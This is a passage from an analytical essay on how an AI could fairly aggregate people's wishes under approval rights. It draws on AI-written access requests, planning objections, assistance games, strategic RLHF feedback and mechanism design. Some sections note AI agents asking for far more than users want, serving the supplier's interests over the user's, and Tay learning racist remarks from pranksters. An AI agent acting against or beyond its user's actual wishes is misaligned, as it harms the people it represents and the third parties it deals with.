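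The guidance still makes requests hard to refuse. The National Law Review's *New ICO Guidance on AI-Assisted SARs* explains that an organisation needs clear evidence, for example that someone is making repeated requests to harass it. It can take up to two extra months over a complex request, but length alone doesn't make a request complex. An organisation may ask what an unclear request means but can't make the requester narrow it, according to the National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Guidance on AI-Assisted Data Subject Access Requests*. But the organisation decides where to search, and the search need only be reasonable and proportionate. If an agent demands forty searches, the organisation has to read the demand but may not have to carry out all forty. An approval right is all or nothing, so it can't be partly fulfilled in this way.

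Firm figures on AI-written access requests are scarce. *Subject Access Requests* (2026), by Ashfords, a law firm that advises organisations on these requests, reports a "huge increase" over the previous 12 months but gives no numbers. Complaints about mishandled requests were already rising in 2023, when the ICO received 15,335 of them, 13.5% more than in the previous year and 45% of all the complaints it received. ITPro's *Disgruntled ex-employees are using ‘weaponized’ data subject access requests to pester firms*, which reported these figures, attributed many of the complaints to disgruntled former employees.

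A requester can also paste an organisation's reply into the same AI tool and have it write the next request. The lawyers Given and Hong (2026), in *No human in the loop?*, describe this as a prospect and do not measure it. If each reply leads to r further requests on average, and r is less than 1, one request eventually produces a total of

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r).

With r at 0.5, the organisation answers two requests on average, and with r at 0.9 it answers ten. If r reaches 1, the expected total has no limit. People usually tire of such correspondence, which keeps r low, but AI agents don't.

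The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* lets public bodies consider refusing requests for official records when a group uses AI to send many related requests as part of a campaign. That makes sense for official records, since one good answer can serve the whole group. It makes less sense for personal data, because each member of the group is asking about herself. It would make no sense for an approval right. If a million heretics used the same agent to refuse the fanatics' wish to punish them, their refusals would be a coordinated campaign, but each heretic would be using the right for its intended purpose.

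### AI-written planning objections

Steve's dispute over the road is most like the disputes over new buildings that come before local councils. In England residents can object to a planning application, and several companies now sell AI-written objections. The Negotiator's *'Supercharged' AI-created nimbyism to jam planning* reports that a service called Objector scans an application for possible policy breaches and writes letters and speeches for £45, and that PlanningObjection.com charges £99 for a letter. Hannah George, a co-founder of Objector, says it "levels the playing field" for residents who can't afford a planning consultant.

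Councils have reported growing numbers of AI-written objections, some of which cite invented policies. The Planning Advisory Service's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations*, written partly for the AI systems themselves, asks them not to make up policies or encourage automated mass submissions. The number of objections a typical scheme now attracts is less certain. *What impact is AI having on planning systems?* (Duck, 2026) quotes Paul Smith of the Strategic Land Group as saying that a single scheme can attract thousands of long objections based on similar templates. This is Smith's own estimate, and he has an interest in the issue because his company deals in development land.

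Planning officers can cope with repetition because they weigh arguments. Haycock (2026), in *AI In Planning Casework*, notes that neighbours used to sign one letter, whereas AI now makes it easy to submit much the same letter many times. He adds that a hundred poor arguments still carry little weight. According to Duck, however, elected councillors pay attention to the number of objections, so repetition can influence them.

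Officials can also use AI to read what AI has written. MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026), a blog post from the UK housing ministry, describes a trial in which a tool summarised three planning consultations in 16 minutes. Staff had needed 18.5 hours. A summary saves work because it can combine a thousand copies of the same argument into one. Under an approval right, the AI could still process a thousand refusals quickly, but it would have to respect each one as a separate decision, even if they were all worded alike.

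Any system that counts people must also verify their identities. In 2024 the London nightclub Heaven temporarily lost its licence, and Westminster City Council received several detailed objections to its reopening. Wells reports in *Businessman pleads guilty to making false statements* that a property executive who lived opposite the club later pleaded guilty to submitting two letters he had falsely attributed to neighbours. He received a conditional discharge and had to pay £111 in costs and surcharge. Detection software suggested that AI had written the letters, but this played no part in the prosecution. He had a real grievance about noise and had also objected under his own name, so the false letters made one person's sincere preference look like that of several people.

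A forged approval could do much more damage than a forged objection. Someone who convincingly poses as Steve could approve a hostile wish about him, and the AI may then change him. The ICO warns that fraudsters may use AI to make identity documents and letters of authority, and it tells organisations to contact the person directly when they suspect this. Approvals would need the same precaution, though it would leave Steve with some of the work his agent was supposed to do.

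### What cheaper bargaining can and cannot do

Shahidi and colleagues are more hopeful about agents in general. They argue that much of the economy is organised around the cost of finding trading partners, negotiating, writing contracts and checking compliance, and that agents could do these things very cheaply. Agents could also make some schemes that economists had considered only in theory practical, by making it cheaper to ask people what they want, enforce their commitments and verify their identity.

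Conditional approval is one scheme that agents could help. In the earlier example of a street with 100 residents, each has a hobby worth 10 to its owner and −1 to each of the other 99. If k of them agree to stop, each gives up 10 and gains k − 1 from the others' silence, so a deal is worthwhile only for a group of at least 12. Residents would have to knock on many doors to bring 12 people together, but agents could find such a group in seconds and make each person's promise depend on the others'. If all 100 stop, everyone goes from −89 to 0.

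This works well if the agents know what each hobby is worth. Suppose they have to ask, and they exempt anyone who says her hobby is worth more to her than the silence. A resident who falsely says this about her trumpet keeps playing while the other 99 stop. She ends up with 10 instead of 0, so she still has a reason to lie even though the agents have spared her the work of negotiating. If everyone makes the same claim, nobody stops.

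Mailath and Postlewaite's result that unanimous consent fails in large groups already assumes that bargaining costs nothing, so agents that lower the cost of bargaining don't prevent the failure. In the example of the factory worth 60, whose smoke costs each of a hundred residents between 0 and 1, only Rosa knows her own loss. An agent that serves her well will still claim a loss of 1 when her loss is 0.5.

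Making claims easier to file can even make matters worse. Suppose the owner has to pay everyone who files a claim, and only ten of the hundred residents file. Even if all ten claim the maximum, the owner pays 10 and opens the factory. The other ninety together lose about 45 and get no compensation. Once agents file the maximum claim for everyone, the claims total 100 and the factory stays shut. Without agents, the factory could open only because most residents did not use their rights, which was unfair to them but prevented a deadlock.

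The residents could share one agent that bargains for the whole group. It would know that their losses total about 50, so it could accept 55 from the owner and give each resident 0.55. But about 45 of the hundred residents lose more than 0.55 and would rather withdraw. If they are allowed to, the agent has to offer them more, which gives the others a reason to claim equally large losses. Forbidding withdrawal would replace the residents' individual rights with a collective one.

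Shahidi and colleagues acknowledge the possibility of this failure in their hopeful chapter. They warn that agents may congest markets, and that everyone may have good reason to use an agent even though the overall result is poor. They consider this especially likely when people have private information or when agents' actions affect third parties, and both conditions hold for Rosa and her neighbours.

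### Whose strategy is it?

Agents don't always do what their users want. The ICO's freedom of information guidance notes that AI may ask for more than the requester is looking for, and Ashfords finds that people who send sprawling access requests may want something much narrower. An organisation that receives such a request may wrongly infer from the AI's aggressive wording that the requester is an aggressive opponent.

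Shahidi and colleagues say such mismatches arise because people can't describe everything they want and agents misinterpret some of what people do describe. The problem grows with the number of things a person cares about. Someone selling a house cares mainly about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of features. Deciding which of other people's wishes about oneself should count is more like buying. If 10,000 people have wishes about Steve and his agent misjudges 2% of them, it makes 200 mistakes. Wrongly refusing a wish might lose him a chess rival, which is less serious than wrongly approving one that might let an AI alter him. A cautious agent will therefore refuse whenever it is unsure, which is sensible for Steve but could block many decisions if every agent did the same.

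The company that supplies the agent also has interests. Schmitz and colleagues point to firms that file compensation claims for a share of the proceeds. Such a firm gains from any claim that pays out, including one that Steve would have dropped to stay on good terms with Bo. Responsibility also becomes hard to assign, because the European test for abuse depends on intent. If Steve only told his agent to look after his interests, and it won him the spare room by striking out Cy's preference, he may not have intended any abuse.

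Many users are also likely to share a few models, so their agents may make the same choice. In the earlier example, a wish needs approval from a thousand villagers, each 99% likely to give it. We can compare a village where people decide independently with one where a single model makes the same decision for everyone.

| | Independent decisions | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of refusals | 10 | 10 |
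| Chance that everyone approves | About 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| Chance that a majority refuses | Practically zero | 1% |

When the villagers' agents share a model, unanimous approval of a wish about many people is much easier to reach, but it is one model's approval repeated a thousand times. Whoever sets the model's defaults therefore has great influence over the result. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to look for ways to exploit agents' decision rules. A fanatic who found a description of his wish that the model accepts would get every villager's approval at once, whereas he would have to deceive independent villagers one by one.

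Some agents will also be more capable than others. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had AI models negotiate purchases for buyers and sellers. Some models got significantly better deals than others, and some overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. If agents also differ in how well they handle scope claims and approvals, people with better agents will get more out of the same rights.

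They may also waste money competing. Suppose the spare room is worth £100 to Steve and £100 to Bo. If both use free agents, each has an even chance of getting it. A better agent costs £20 and raises its user's chance to 80% if the other person uses a free one.

| | Bo uses a free agent | Bo pays for a better one |
|---|---|---|
| Steve uses a free agent | £50 each | Steve £20, Bo £60 |
| Steve pays for a better one | Steve £60, Bo £20 | £30 each |

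Each man does better by paying, whether or not the other pays, so both pay. They are back to an even chance, but each has £20 less. If Bo can't afford the better agent, he keeps his £20 but usually loses the room.

Inequality of this kind existed before AI. Duck points out that developers had professional consultants when most residents had none, and that cheap AI has narrowed the gap. A £45 objection letter could widen inequality among neighbours while reducing it between them and the developer.

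## Does the problem disappear if an AI infers preferences instead of asking?

An agent can help Steve by lying only if somebody relies on its reports. A sufficiently capable AI might ignore those reports and infer what Steve wants. Nobody would then have to report anything, so nobody could gain from a false report. This is probably the best reply to the worry about lying, but how well it works depends on how the AI learns what people want. It could watch what they do, or learn from feedback they give during its training. In CEV's ideal case, it would know everyone's idealized wishes perfectly.

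### Behaviour as a ballot

In an *assistance game*, a robot acts for one person and learns her aims by watching her. She has no reason to mislead it, because it is trying to get her what she wants. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people with different aims. The robot tries to maximize the total of everyone's rewards, but each person would like it to maximize her own, so she may gain by acting as if she had different aims.

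Suppose a household robot observes how many hours a week each resident gardens, and then gardens for the average of those hours. Steve enjoys gardening for 6 hours and would like the robot to do 6 as well. Bo gardens for 2. If Steve gardens for 6 hours, the robot does 4. If he gardens for 10, it does 6, so he can get the result he wants by gardening more than he enjoys, which is the same trick Ana used with the thermostat.

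In a second paper that December, also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that such tricks are easy to work out. Many learning methods, like the gardening robot's, match the robot's behaviour to the average of what it has seen. A person who knows how the others behave can then quickly find her best deception, so she can't assume the calculation is too hard for her neighbours. But deception doesn't always help. In a test on a small grid in the first paper, one person's best route was the honest one when the other person shared some of her tastes, but not when he shared none.

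Gibbard's theorem about lotteries also applies when an AI watches people instead of asking them, at least if their actions have no other consequences for them, because their behaviour takes the place of the ballot. Fickinger and colleagues give a real example of what can go wrong: Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn conversation from its users. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks.

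### When acting a part is expensive

Steve's trick requires four extra hours of digging. Fickinger and colleagues propose using this kind of sacrifice to keep people honest. Suppose people value outcomes in whole numbers from 0 to M, and care β times as much about the results of their own actions as about what the robot does. Anyone who acts against her own tastes then loses at least β, while the robot can give her at most M in return. If β is greater than M, she has no reason to pretend.

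A smaller sacrifice also helps deter deception. Suppose an AI watches what Steve, Bo and Ann each cook for themselves, then cooks the most popular dish for everyone, drawing lots to break ties. Bo cooks soup and Ann cooks fish. Steve values curry at 0.5, soup at 0.4 and fish at 0.1. If he cooks curry, the three dishes tie and the shared meal is worth 0.33 to him on average. If he cooks soup, soup wins and the shared meal is worth 0.4. Cooking soup gains him 0.07 on the shared meal but loses him 0.1 on his own, so he will cook curry if he cares equally about both meals. Fickinger and colleagues calculated that in a vote like this one, with three people and three options, a person has a reason to deceive in a third of all possible cases if she loses nothing by her own action, but in only a ninth if she cares equally about her own action and the shared result.

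This protection weakens as the AI does more. If it cooks the winning dish for a month after watching one dinner, Steve gains about 2 in total and still gives up only 0.1. An AI that acted on people's wishes for centuries after watching them for a few years would make almost any pretense worthwhile.

The preferences that matter most to an approval right are also the easiest to misrepresent. Steve has to do some gardening to exaggerate his love of it, but Erin can wince every time Dave cracks his knuckles with almost no effort. Steve can likewise act offended whenever Cy offers an opinion about him, hoping the AI will infer a refusal.

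### Do people really perform for an AI?

Experiments show fairly clearly that people change their behaviour when they think an AI is learning from them, but less clearly why. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies that use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. TRIADS, a data science institute at the researchers' university, describes an earlier study in which the team told some of 213 participants that their answers would train an AI. Those participants rejected unfair offers more often than the rest, although each rejection cost them money, so the prospect of losing money does not always stop people from changing their behaviour.

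The participants may not have been acting strategically. The change in their behavior persisted after the training ended, when it could no longer teach the AI anything. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggests that the experiment may simply have brought out a natural dislike of unfair offers. An AI that took their choices as typical would still have been wrong about how people usually choose.

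People also adapt to how they think an AI will judge them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants. In one, people imagined applying to a college and rated, on a seven-point scale, how analytically they would approach a task. Those who expected an AI to assess them averaged 6.00, and those who expected a human averaged 5.59. Participants mostly believed that an AI would favor analysis over intuition, which may not be true. Steve could similarly misunderstand how the AI learns and exaggerate the wrong thing, which would leave both him and the AI worse off.

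In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), about 47% of participants described clearly adapting their behaviour to recommendation algorithms in daily life, 28% said they did not, and the rest gave ambiguous answers. Some wanted to help the algorithm understand them, while others wanted to hide something from it. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes research on social media users who write in coded language or switch accounts because they distrust a platform's moderation. An AI that inferred approvals from behaviour would have to distinguish people who want to be understood from people who are hiding something, and both groups would know it was trying to do so.

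### Learning from raters

Developers of language models already learn preferences from many people. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns from these comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

When raters disagree, the reward model has to combine their opinions. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a flexible enough reward model with enough data ranks answers as a voting rule called the Borda count would. Each answer's score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. Suppose three raters rank answers A, B and C in that order, while two rank them B, A, C. If everyone compares every pair, A wins 8 comparisons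 and B wins 7. If the two raters who like B best falsely say they prefer C to A, A wins only 6, and B comes first with 7.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that anyone who collects feedback has to think about the raters' incentives. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses these incentives in a model with k raters. Each rater gives a fixed weight to each feature of an answer, labels a fixed set of comparisons, and may label them as if her weights were different. The designer wants the AI to maximize the raters' average satisfaction.

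Their simplest example has two raters. Ann cares only about how detailed an answer is, and Bo only about how warm it is.

| | Detail | Warmth | Total value if both are honest | Total value if Ann lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Answer B | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

If Ann labels the comparisons honestly, the AI chooses answer A, which is worth 1/2 to her and 1/2 to Bo. If she labels them as though she disliked warmth as much as she likes detail, the AI chooses answer B, which is worth 3/4 to her and nothing to Bo. In a larger example, one rater pretends to care intensely about a feature that doesn't matter to anybody, and this makes the result almost as bad as it can be for everyone else.

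### What honest feedback costs

A designer could insist on a training method that gives no rater any reason to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, where k is the number of raters. Suppose ten people are choosing a shared dinner. Each has a different favourite dish, worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the others, and everybody values pizza at 0.99. Pizza is the best choice, with an average satisfaction of 0.99. Drawing one person by lot and serving her favourite gives nobody a reason to lie, but the average is only about 0.1.

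In general, a cleverer rule can't ensure that the pizza is chosen. The proof turns any vote into a rating problem, so Gibbard's theorem applies. Every strategy-proof method must therefore let one rater decide, choose between two fixed options, or mix such rules. If any of hundreds of dishes could be the compromise, a rule that picks two in advance will almost always miss the right one. More data doesn't help, because the loss comes from the rule, not from errors in estimating what people want.

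The same paper gets round this result by restricting the problem and accepting a small incentive to lie. Its method estimates each rater's weights from her labels, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the option with the best worst-case result across the weights within those margins. As with the flatmates' thermostat, taking the median removes most of the gain from exaggerating. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons she labels, so four times as many labels halve it.

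The restriction is severe, though, because the AI must be able to adjust each feature of its behaviour without affecting the others. Ann's lie worked because answer B offers more detail but less warmth, and the restriction rules out trade-offs of this kind. The median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If 51 people give a feature a weight of 0 and 49 give it a weight of 10, the median is 0 and the average is 4.9. The method comes close to the best result only when the median and average are close, which they won't be if a minority cares intensely.

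The worst case may be rare in practice. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, consider an AI that faces many questions with two possible answers each and may answer by lottery. They find that ordinary RLHF has the same average effect as drawing a rater at random for each question and copying her label. This rewards exaggeration. A rater with a mild preference might honestly choose her preferred answer 60% of the time, but if she is one of ten raters and always chooses it, she raises its chance by 4 percentage points. A method that records only which answer each person favours, and follows the choice of one person drawn at random, removes this incentive. Developers can train a single model to reproduce the lottery's average effect, at least approximately, instead of running the lottery for every question.

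Wojtowicz and colleagues tried this method on four datasets of people's real choices, about donated kidneys, charitable food, runaway trolleys and language models' answers (the last with 2,387 raters). In each, the method lost only a limited part of the best achievable welfare.

But they also prove that the loss can be almost total when one person or a small group cares very much about something and nearly everyone else mildly wants the opposite. None of their four datasets has this pattern, but the example of Dave's knuckles does if everyone else would only slightly prefer him to stop. So a method that makes honesty safe in ordinary feedback can fail in the cases where people would want an approval right.

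Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that raters often have no settled opinion and make one up on the spot. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A designer who searches raters' labels for strategic misreporting will therefore find many people who were only guessing.

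### If the AI already knows

Now suppose the AI knows everyone's idealized wishes perfectly, without having to learn them from anything people say or do. Lies are then useless, so Steve gains nothing by claiming that the spare room is worth 5 to him when it is worth 2, and the AI learns nothing from Erin's winces. The AI can also tell whether Vera, who refuses to give blood, is a sincere objector, a holdout or a blackmailer.

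The AI also infers why Steve refuses to let Cy's preference count. But the designer still has to define whether approving means not minding that Cy has a say or wanting his preference to count, because Steve's refusal is false only in the first sense.

Something similar happens with scope claims. The AI would know that Ann never thought about Steve when she wished for a road, that Bo's concern for Steve's hearing is a pretence, and exactly how badly the traffic would disturb Steve's sleep. But these facts don't settle whether a road that keeps Steve awake is his own concern in the sense that gives him a right to refuse it. Even after idealization, Ann and Steve could agree on every fact and still disagree about that.

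Sincere refusals also remain, and they can leave everyone else worse off. Wojtowicz and colleagues studied a related protection, a guarantee that no person's welfare falls below a certain floor. They treated all the raters' preferences as known, so nobody could gain by lying. The floor gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. In the data on language models, average welfare fell further as the floor rose, and most of the loss came from a small number of people whose wishes were hard to reconcile with everyone else's. A welfare floor differs from a right of refusal, but both can lower many people's welfare to protect a few, even when those few are sincere.

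Bargaining also remains a problem, because a delegate who represents a person perfectly will bargain for her. PCEV's delegates already have perfect knowledge, and the fanatics still get their way. Rosa and her neighbours offer a milder example. Once everyone knows that the hundred residents would lose 50 in total from the smoke, Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem about private information no longer applies. The factory is worth 60, which leaves 10 to share. But if each delegate insists on 0.2 more than her resident's loss, the demands add up to 70 and the factory stays shut. No one has lied, but each delegate wants more of the 10, and none can open the factory by giving way alone.

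An AI that knows people's preferences perfectly can tell when a blackmailer is bluffing, but Vera's threat becomes credible again if the procedure lets her delegate make a binding commitment first. The designer therefore still has to decide who may make binding commitments and when.

People could also respond by changing what they want. Even an AI that detects every lie would still reward people who have advantageous preferences. If people who are deeply attached to a habit can ask for more in return for giving it up, Erin has a reason to become attached to humming. She might start for the money, but if she comes to love it, a perfectly informed AI would find her refusal to stop sincere. Changing preferences is slower and riskier than lying, and idealization might undo some of the change. Still, parents who want their children to have influence could raise them to hold uncompromising views.

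### Predicting one person

Current models are far from perfect at predicting how individuals would answer questions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tests "digital twins", language models that try to answer questions as a particular person would. Twins with rich data about the person had an average accuracy of 0.748, meaning they missed by about a quarter of the scale on average. Twins with only demographic information scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The extra data made the twins somewhat better at predicting who would answer higher or lower than other people, but the researchers suspect that the twins rely mostly on stereotypes.

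*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) finds a similar pattern in personality questionnaires. Many models had low average errors because they stayed close to the average person. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits. Personality isn't the same as a wish about one's neighbour, and these results may understate what is now possible, since today's best models are much stronger than GPT-4. But the tendency could persist. Halpern and colleagues explain that methods that fit a model to one user from a handful of her choices describe her as a combination of a few patterns that she shares with other users. Someone with an unusual wish may not fit any such combination.

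When an AI adds up many people's wishes, such errors may hardly matter. If it misjudges each of a thousand people's wishes about a road by 25 points on a 100-point scale, and the errors are independent, the average will usually be off by less than one point. When only Dave's approval counts, no other errors can offset a mistake about him. Nearly everyone else wants to be rid of the habit, so an AI whose predictions lean towards the typical person would predict that Dave approves of the change.

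A model can have a high accuracy score and still make this kind of mistake. If one person in a hundred would refuse a certain wish, a model that predicts approval for everybody is right 99% of the time but misses every refusal. A model that predicts refusal more readily can make the opposite mistake, and a single wrongly predicted refusal is enough to block a wish that needs everyone's approval. The AI could avoid both mistakes by asking people directly, but then they could lie again.

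## Can payments and partial rights keep refusals honest?

An AI that asks people what they want can make lying expensive. Under the best-known scheme, people pay only if their reports change the decision, which is why the charge is usually called the *pivot payment*. They pay for the loss that the change causes everyone else. Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, proposed such a charge for shared goods, and Groves independently based his payment scheme on much the same idea. Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, trace the principle to the economist William Vickrey and themselves call the tax "bizarre".

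### Paying for the difference you make

The road is worth +3 to Ann, +3 to Bo and −4 to Steve. If all three report these values, the total is +2 and the AI builds it. Without Ann's report, the total would be −1 and the AI would not build it. Her report leaves the other two worse off by 1 in total, because Bo gains 3 and Steve loses 4, so she pays 1. Bo pays 1 for the same reason. The AI would build the road with or without Steve's report, so he pays nothing, but he receives nothing either.

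| | Value of the road | Total without this person | Payment | Result after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +3 | −1 | 1 | +2 |
| Bo | +3 | −1 | 1 | +2 |
| Steve | −4 | +6 | 0 | −4 |

Nobody can gain by lying on their own. Ann's payment depends only on what Bo and Steve say, so she still pays 1 if she claims that the road is worth 10 to her. If she claims that it is worth only 0.5, the road isn't built and she loses her gain of 2. Steve can stop the road by claiming a loss of 7, but because his report changes the decision, he would have to pay 6, the road's value to Ann and Bo, to avoid a loss of 4.

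If the other people's reports add up to s, a person can either accept the decision they imply and pay nothing, or reverse it and pay the absolute value of s. If she reports honestly, she reverses the decision exactly when doing so is worth the price to her.

The scheme makes honesty safe by counting Steve's refusal as one more number in the sum. Tideman and Tullock say each voter has an "entitlement to the consequence of one's abstention", and if Steve abstains, a road gets built. The same arithmetic could hurt him much more. If a million fanatics each valued his punishment at 1, and he valued avoiding it at 500,000, the AI would punish him. The fanatics would pay nothing, because none of them alone would change the decision.

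Tideman and Tullock discuss a milder case, where a town tears down a man's house to make a park. They expect voters to want constitutional limits on such proposals, like a ban on proposing to take a person's property without reasonable compensation. An approval right is one of these limits. The pivot payment can therefore keep people honest about the preferences that the right allows to count, but it can't replace the right.

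It also can't compensate Steve. If the AI offered to cover whatever loss he claimed, he would claim more than 4. Giving him Ann's and Bo's payments wouldn't work either. By claiming a loss of 5.9, he would raise each payment from 1 to 2.9 without stopping the road, and collect 5.8 for a loss of 4. The money has to leave the group or go to waste. Tideman and Tullock think splitting it equally among the voters would do little harm with more than a hundred or so voters, since one vote would then rarely tip the decision and usually nobody would owe anything.

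Collusion is a more serious weakness. Suppose Steve has a friend who doesn't care about the road, and each of them claims a loss of 10. The total is −14, so the road isn't built. With only one of their claims, the total would still be −4, so neither claim changes the decision by itself and neither man pays. Two people who exaggerate enough can block anything without paying. Tideman and Tullock admit that coalitions can exploit their process, and Clarke left side deals out of most of his analysis. An AI agent that served both Steve and his friend could coordinate their claims instantly.

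In *An experiment in the demand-revealing process*, Tideman (1983) reports on groups of 10 to 60 people who used the scheme. It was somewhat slow but not otherwise difficult. The result differed from a majority vote in about a tenth of cases, and the efficiency gain from these reversals was only 2.25%. Many users liked being able to express how strongly they felt, but others strongly resisted giving up one person, one vote. In *Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl note that later experience and Vickrey's own warnings suggested that his exact scheme was usually impractical.

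### Where the missing money goes

Now suppose Steve may refuse the road unless a payment leaves him no worse off. The designer wants the AI to build the road whenever its benefits exceed its costs. She also wants honest reports, full compensation for Steve, voluntary payments from Ann and Bo, and no outside money.

If Steve is to report honestly, the sum he receives for the road can't depend on the loss he claims. The road is worth building whenever his loss is below 6, so he must get about 6 to be satisfied even if he would lose 5.99. Ann's payment can't depend on her own claim either. Given what the others want, the road is worth building whenever it is worth more than 1 to her, so she can't owe more than about 1, or she would sometimes refuse to join a worthwhile project. The same goes for Bo. Ann and Bo together pay at most about 2 and Steve needs about 6, which leaves a shortfall of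 about 4.

A government could cover the gap of 4. The AI could also collect it from Ann and Bo as a compulsory tax, owed whether or not they want the road. The pivot payment avoids the gap because it doesn't compensate Steve. The only other option is to give up some worthwhile roads.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that the problem can arise with just one buyer and one seller, if each knows only their own value and either might value the thing more. Segal and Whinston, in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, extend the result to many kinds of rights. They find that when two people bargain from full ownership, an outsider who wants every worthwhile deal to succeed must on average contribute the entire gain from the deals. The factory that is worth 60 to its owner and costs Steve 40 shows why. The owner can owe at most 40 and Steve must receive at least 60,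 so the outsider must supply the missing 20, which equals their entire gain from the deal.

Without an outsider, some deals that could benefit both sides have to fail. If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, the best possible scheme completes a sale only when the buyer's value is at least 0.25 higher than the seller's. This loses about 16% of the possible gain.

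Two people can avoid the problem if they already know that a deal is worthwhile. If the factory is never worth less than 60 and Steve never loses more than 40, a fixed price of 50 suits both, and neither has to report anything. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) considers AI agents that negotiate over renovating buildings without knowing this in advance. It says the question in this harder case is "which property to relax, and at what price".

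### Dividing the right

Instead of adjusting the payments, a designer can adjust what each person owns at the start. Neeman's remedy is to divide the right, because residents overstate their losses when they hold it and understate them when the firm holds it. If the right is split between residents and the firm in some proportion, the two temptations might cancel out.

Neeman cites an auction for pollution rights, proposed by William Samuelson in 1985, that works in this way. Suppose Steve and Bo each own half of the spare room. Both submit a bid, and the higher bidder gets the room and pays the other man half of the average bid. If the room's value v to each man is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, each does best to bid

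b = 1/6 + 2v/3,

provided that the other does the same. If the room is worth 0.2 to Steve, he bids 0.3, because he will probably be selling his half. If it is worth 0.8, he bids 0.7, because he will probably be buying Bo's. Neither bid is honest, but the man who values the room more still bids more and gets it. Both men expect to do better than if they had kept their halves, and the scheme needs no outside money.

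Neeman applies the same idea to a factory that can run at any level between zero and full capacity. The firm may produce up to a level γ without asking anyone, and any resident may stop it from going further. He proves that in some cases, for a range of values of γ, a mediator can achieve everything the designer wanted. Each person does best by being honest as long as the others are honest, production is always efficient, the payments balance, and everyone expects to do at least as well as their rights alone would guarantee.

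The proof relies on several conditions. Each person's value is private and independent of everyone else's, but everybody knows how likely the various values are. People care about money and pollution separately. Each further bit of pollution harms residents at least as much as the last, and each further bit of production adds no more profit than the last. Finally, no division of the right will work unless there is enough money to reward everyone for honesty without leaving anyone below what their right guarantees.

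In Neeman's example with fifteen residents, the bargain succeeds if the firm may use between 53.1% and 53.8% of its capacity. When he makes the effects of production on profits and residents slightly more curved, no division works, though the bargain fails only narrowly. Neeman finds it reassuring that the solution is a range, since this leaves legislators room for small mistakes, but the range in the first example is only 0.7 percentage points wide.

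For cases where no division works, Neeman suggests compulsory arbitration. He measures coercion by how much worse off a person expects to be than if she had relied on her right. In a simpler model, everyone knows the factory's value r, profits and losses rise in proportion to production, and some residents may lose nothing. If the average resident's loss differs from the factory's value per resident, the total coercion in a large group is at most

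2r·e^(−Cn),

where n is the number of residents and C is a positive constant. It therefore shrinks very quickly as the group grows. It also falls entirely on the firm, which still makes a profit.

This seems to let the factory open when it is worth 60 and each of a hundred residents would lose between 0 and 1, but it leaves the residents with almost none of the right to clean air. Neeman's formula sets the firm's share of that right equal to the chance that the factory is worth opening when one of the residents loses nothing. Here that chance is about 99.99%, so the residents keep about 0.01%. If the factory were worth only 40, they would keep nearly all of it. In a large group, his solution comes close to giving the whole right to whichever side probably has more at stake. This prevents a deadlock, but a resident who hates smoke is hardly better protected than if an official had ordered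 the factory to open.

Some rights are also much easier to divide than others. Steve could have the right to drum for five hours a week, pay Bo for any extra hours and accept money from Bo to play less. Dave's character can't be divided this way. The nearest equivalent would be a lottery that gives him an even chance of staying as he is, which few people would consider half a right.

### A right to refuse or a right to compensation

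Lawyers have a different way of weakening a right without abolishing it. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes two ways the law can protect what someone is entitled to. Under a *property rule*, other people can get it only by paying a price the owner accepts. Under a *liability rule*, they can take it without the owner's consent if they pay what a court or another public body thinks it is worth.

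Their main example is a tract of land that a town wants for a park. It has 1,000 owners, each of whom values their parcel at $8,000, and 100,000 townspeople would pay an average of $100 each for the park. The park is therefore worth $10 million and costs the owners $8 million. But if enough owners hold out for more than $10,000, there will be no park. Compulsory purchase at $8,000 a parcel prevents this.

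One owner, Taney, may say his land is worth $12,000 to him. He could be bluffing, or he could be sentimentally attached to the place, and we can't tell which from the prices his neighbours accepted. Compulsory purchase pays him the going rate either way, so he gains nothing by bluffing, but he is underpaid if he is telling the truth.

Either side of a dispute can hold the right, and the law can protect that right in either of two ways, so there are four possible rules for Steve's drums.

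| | Right to refuse | Right to compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Bo has a right to quiet | Steve may drum only if Bo agrees | Steve may drum if he pays Bo for the harm |
| Steve has a right to drum | Bo must buy Steve's silence at a price Steve accepts | Bo may stop the drumming if he pays Steve for his loss |

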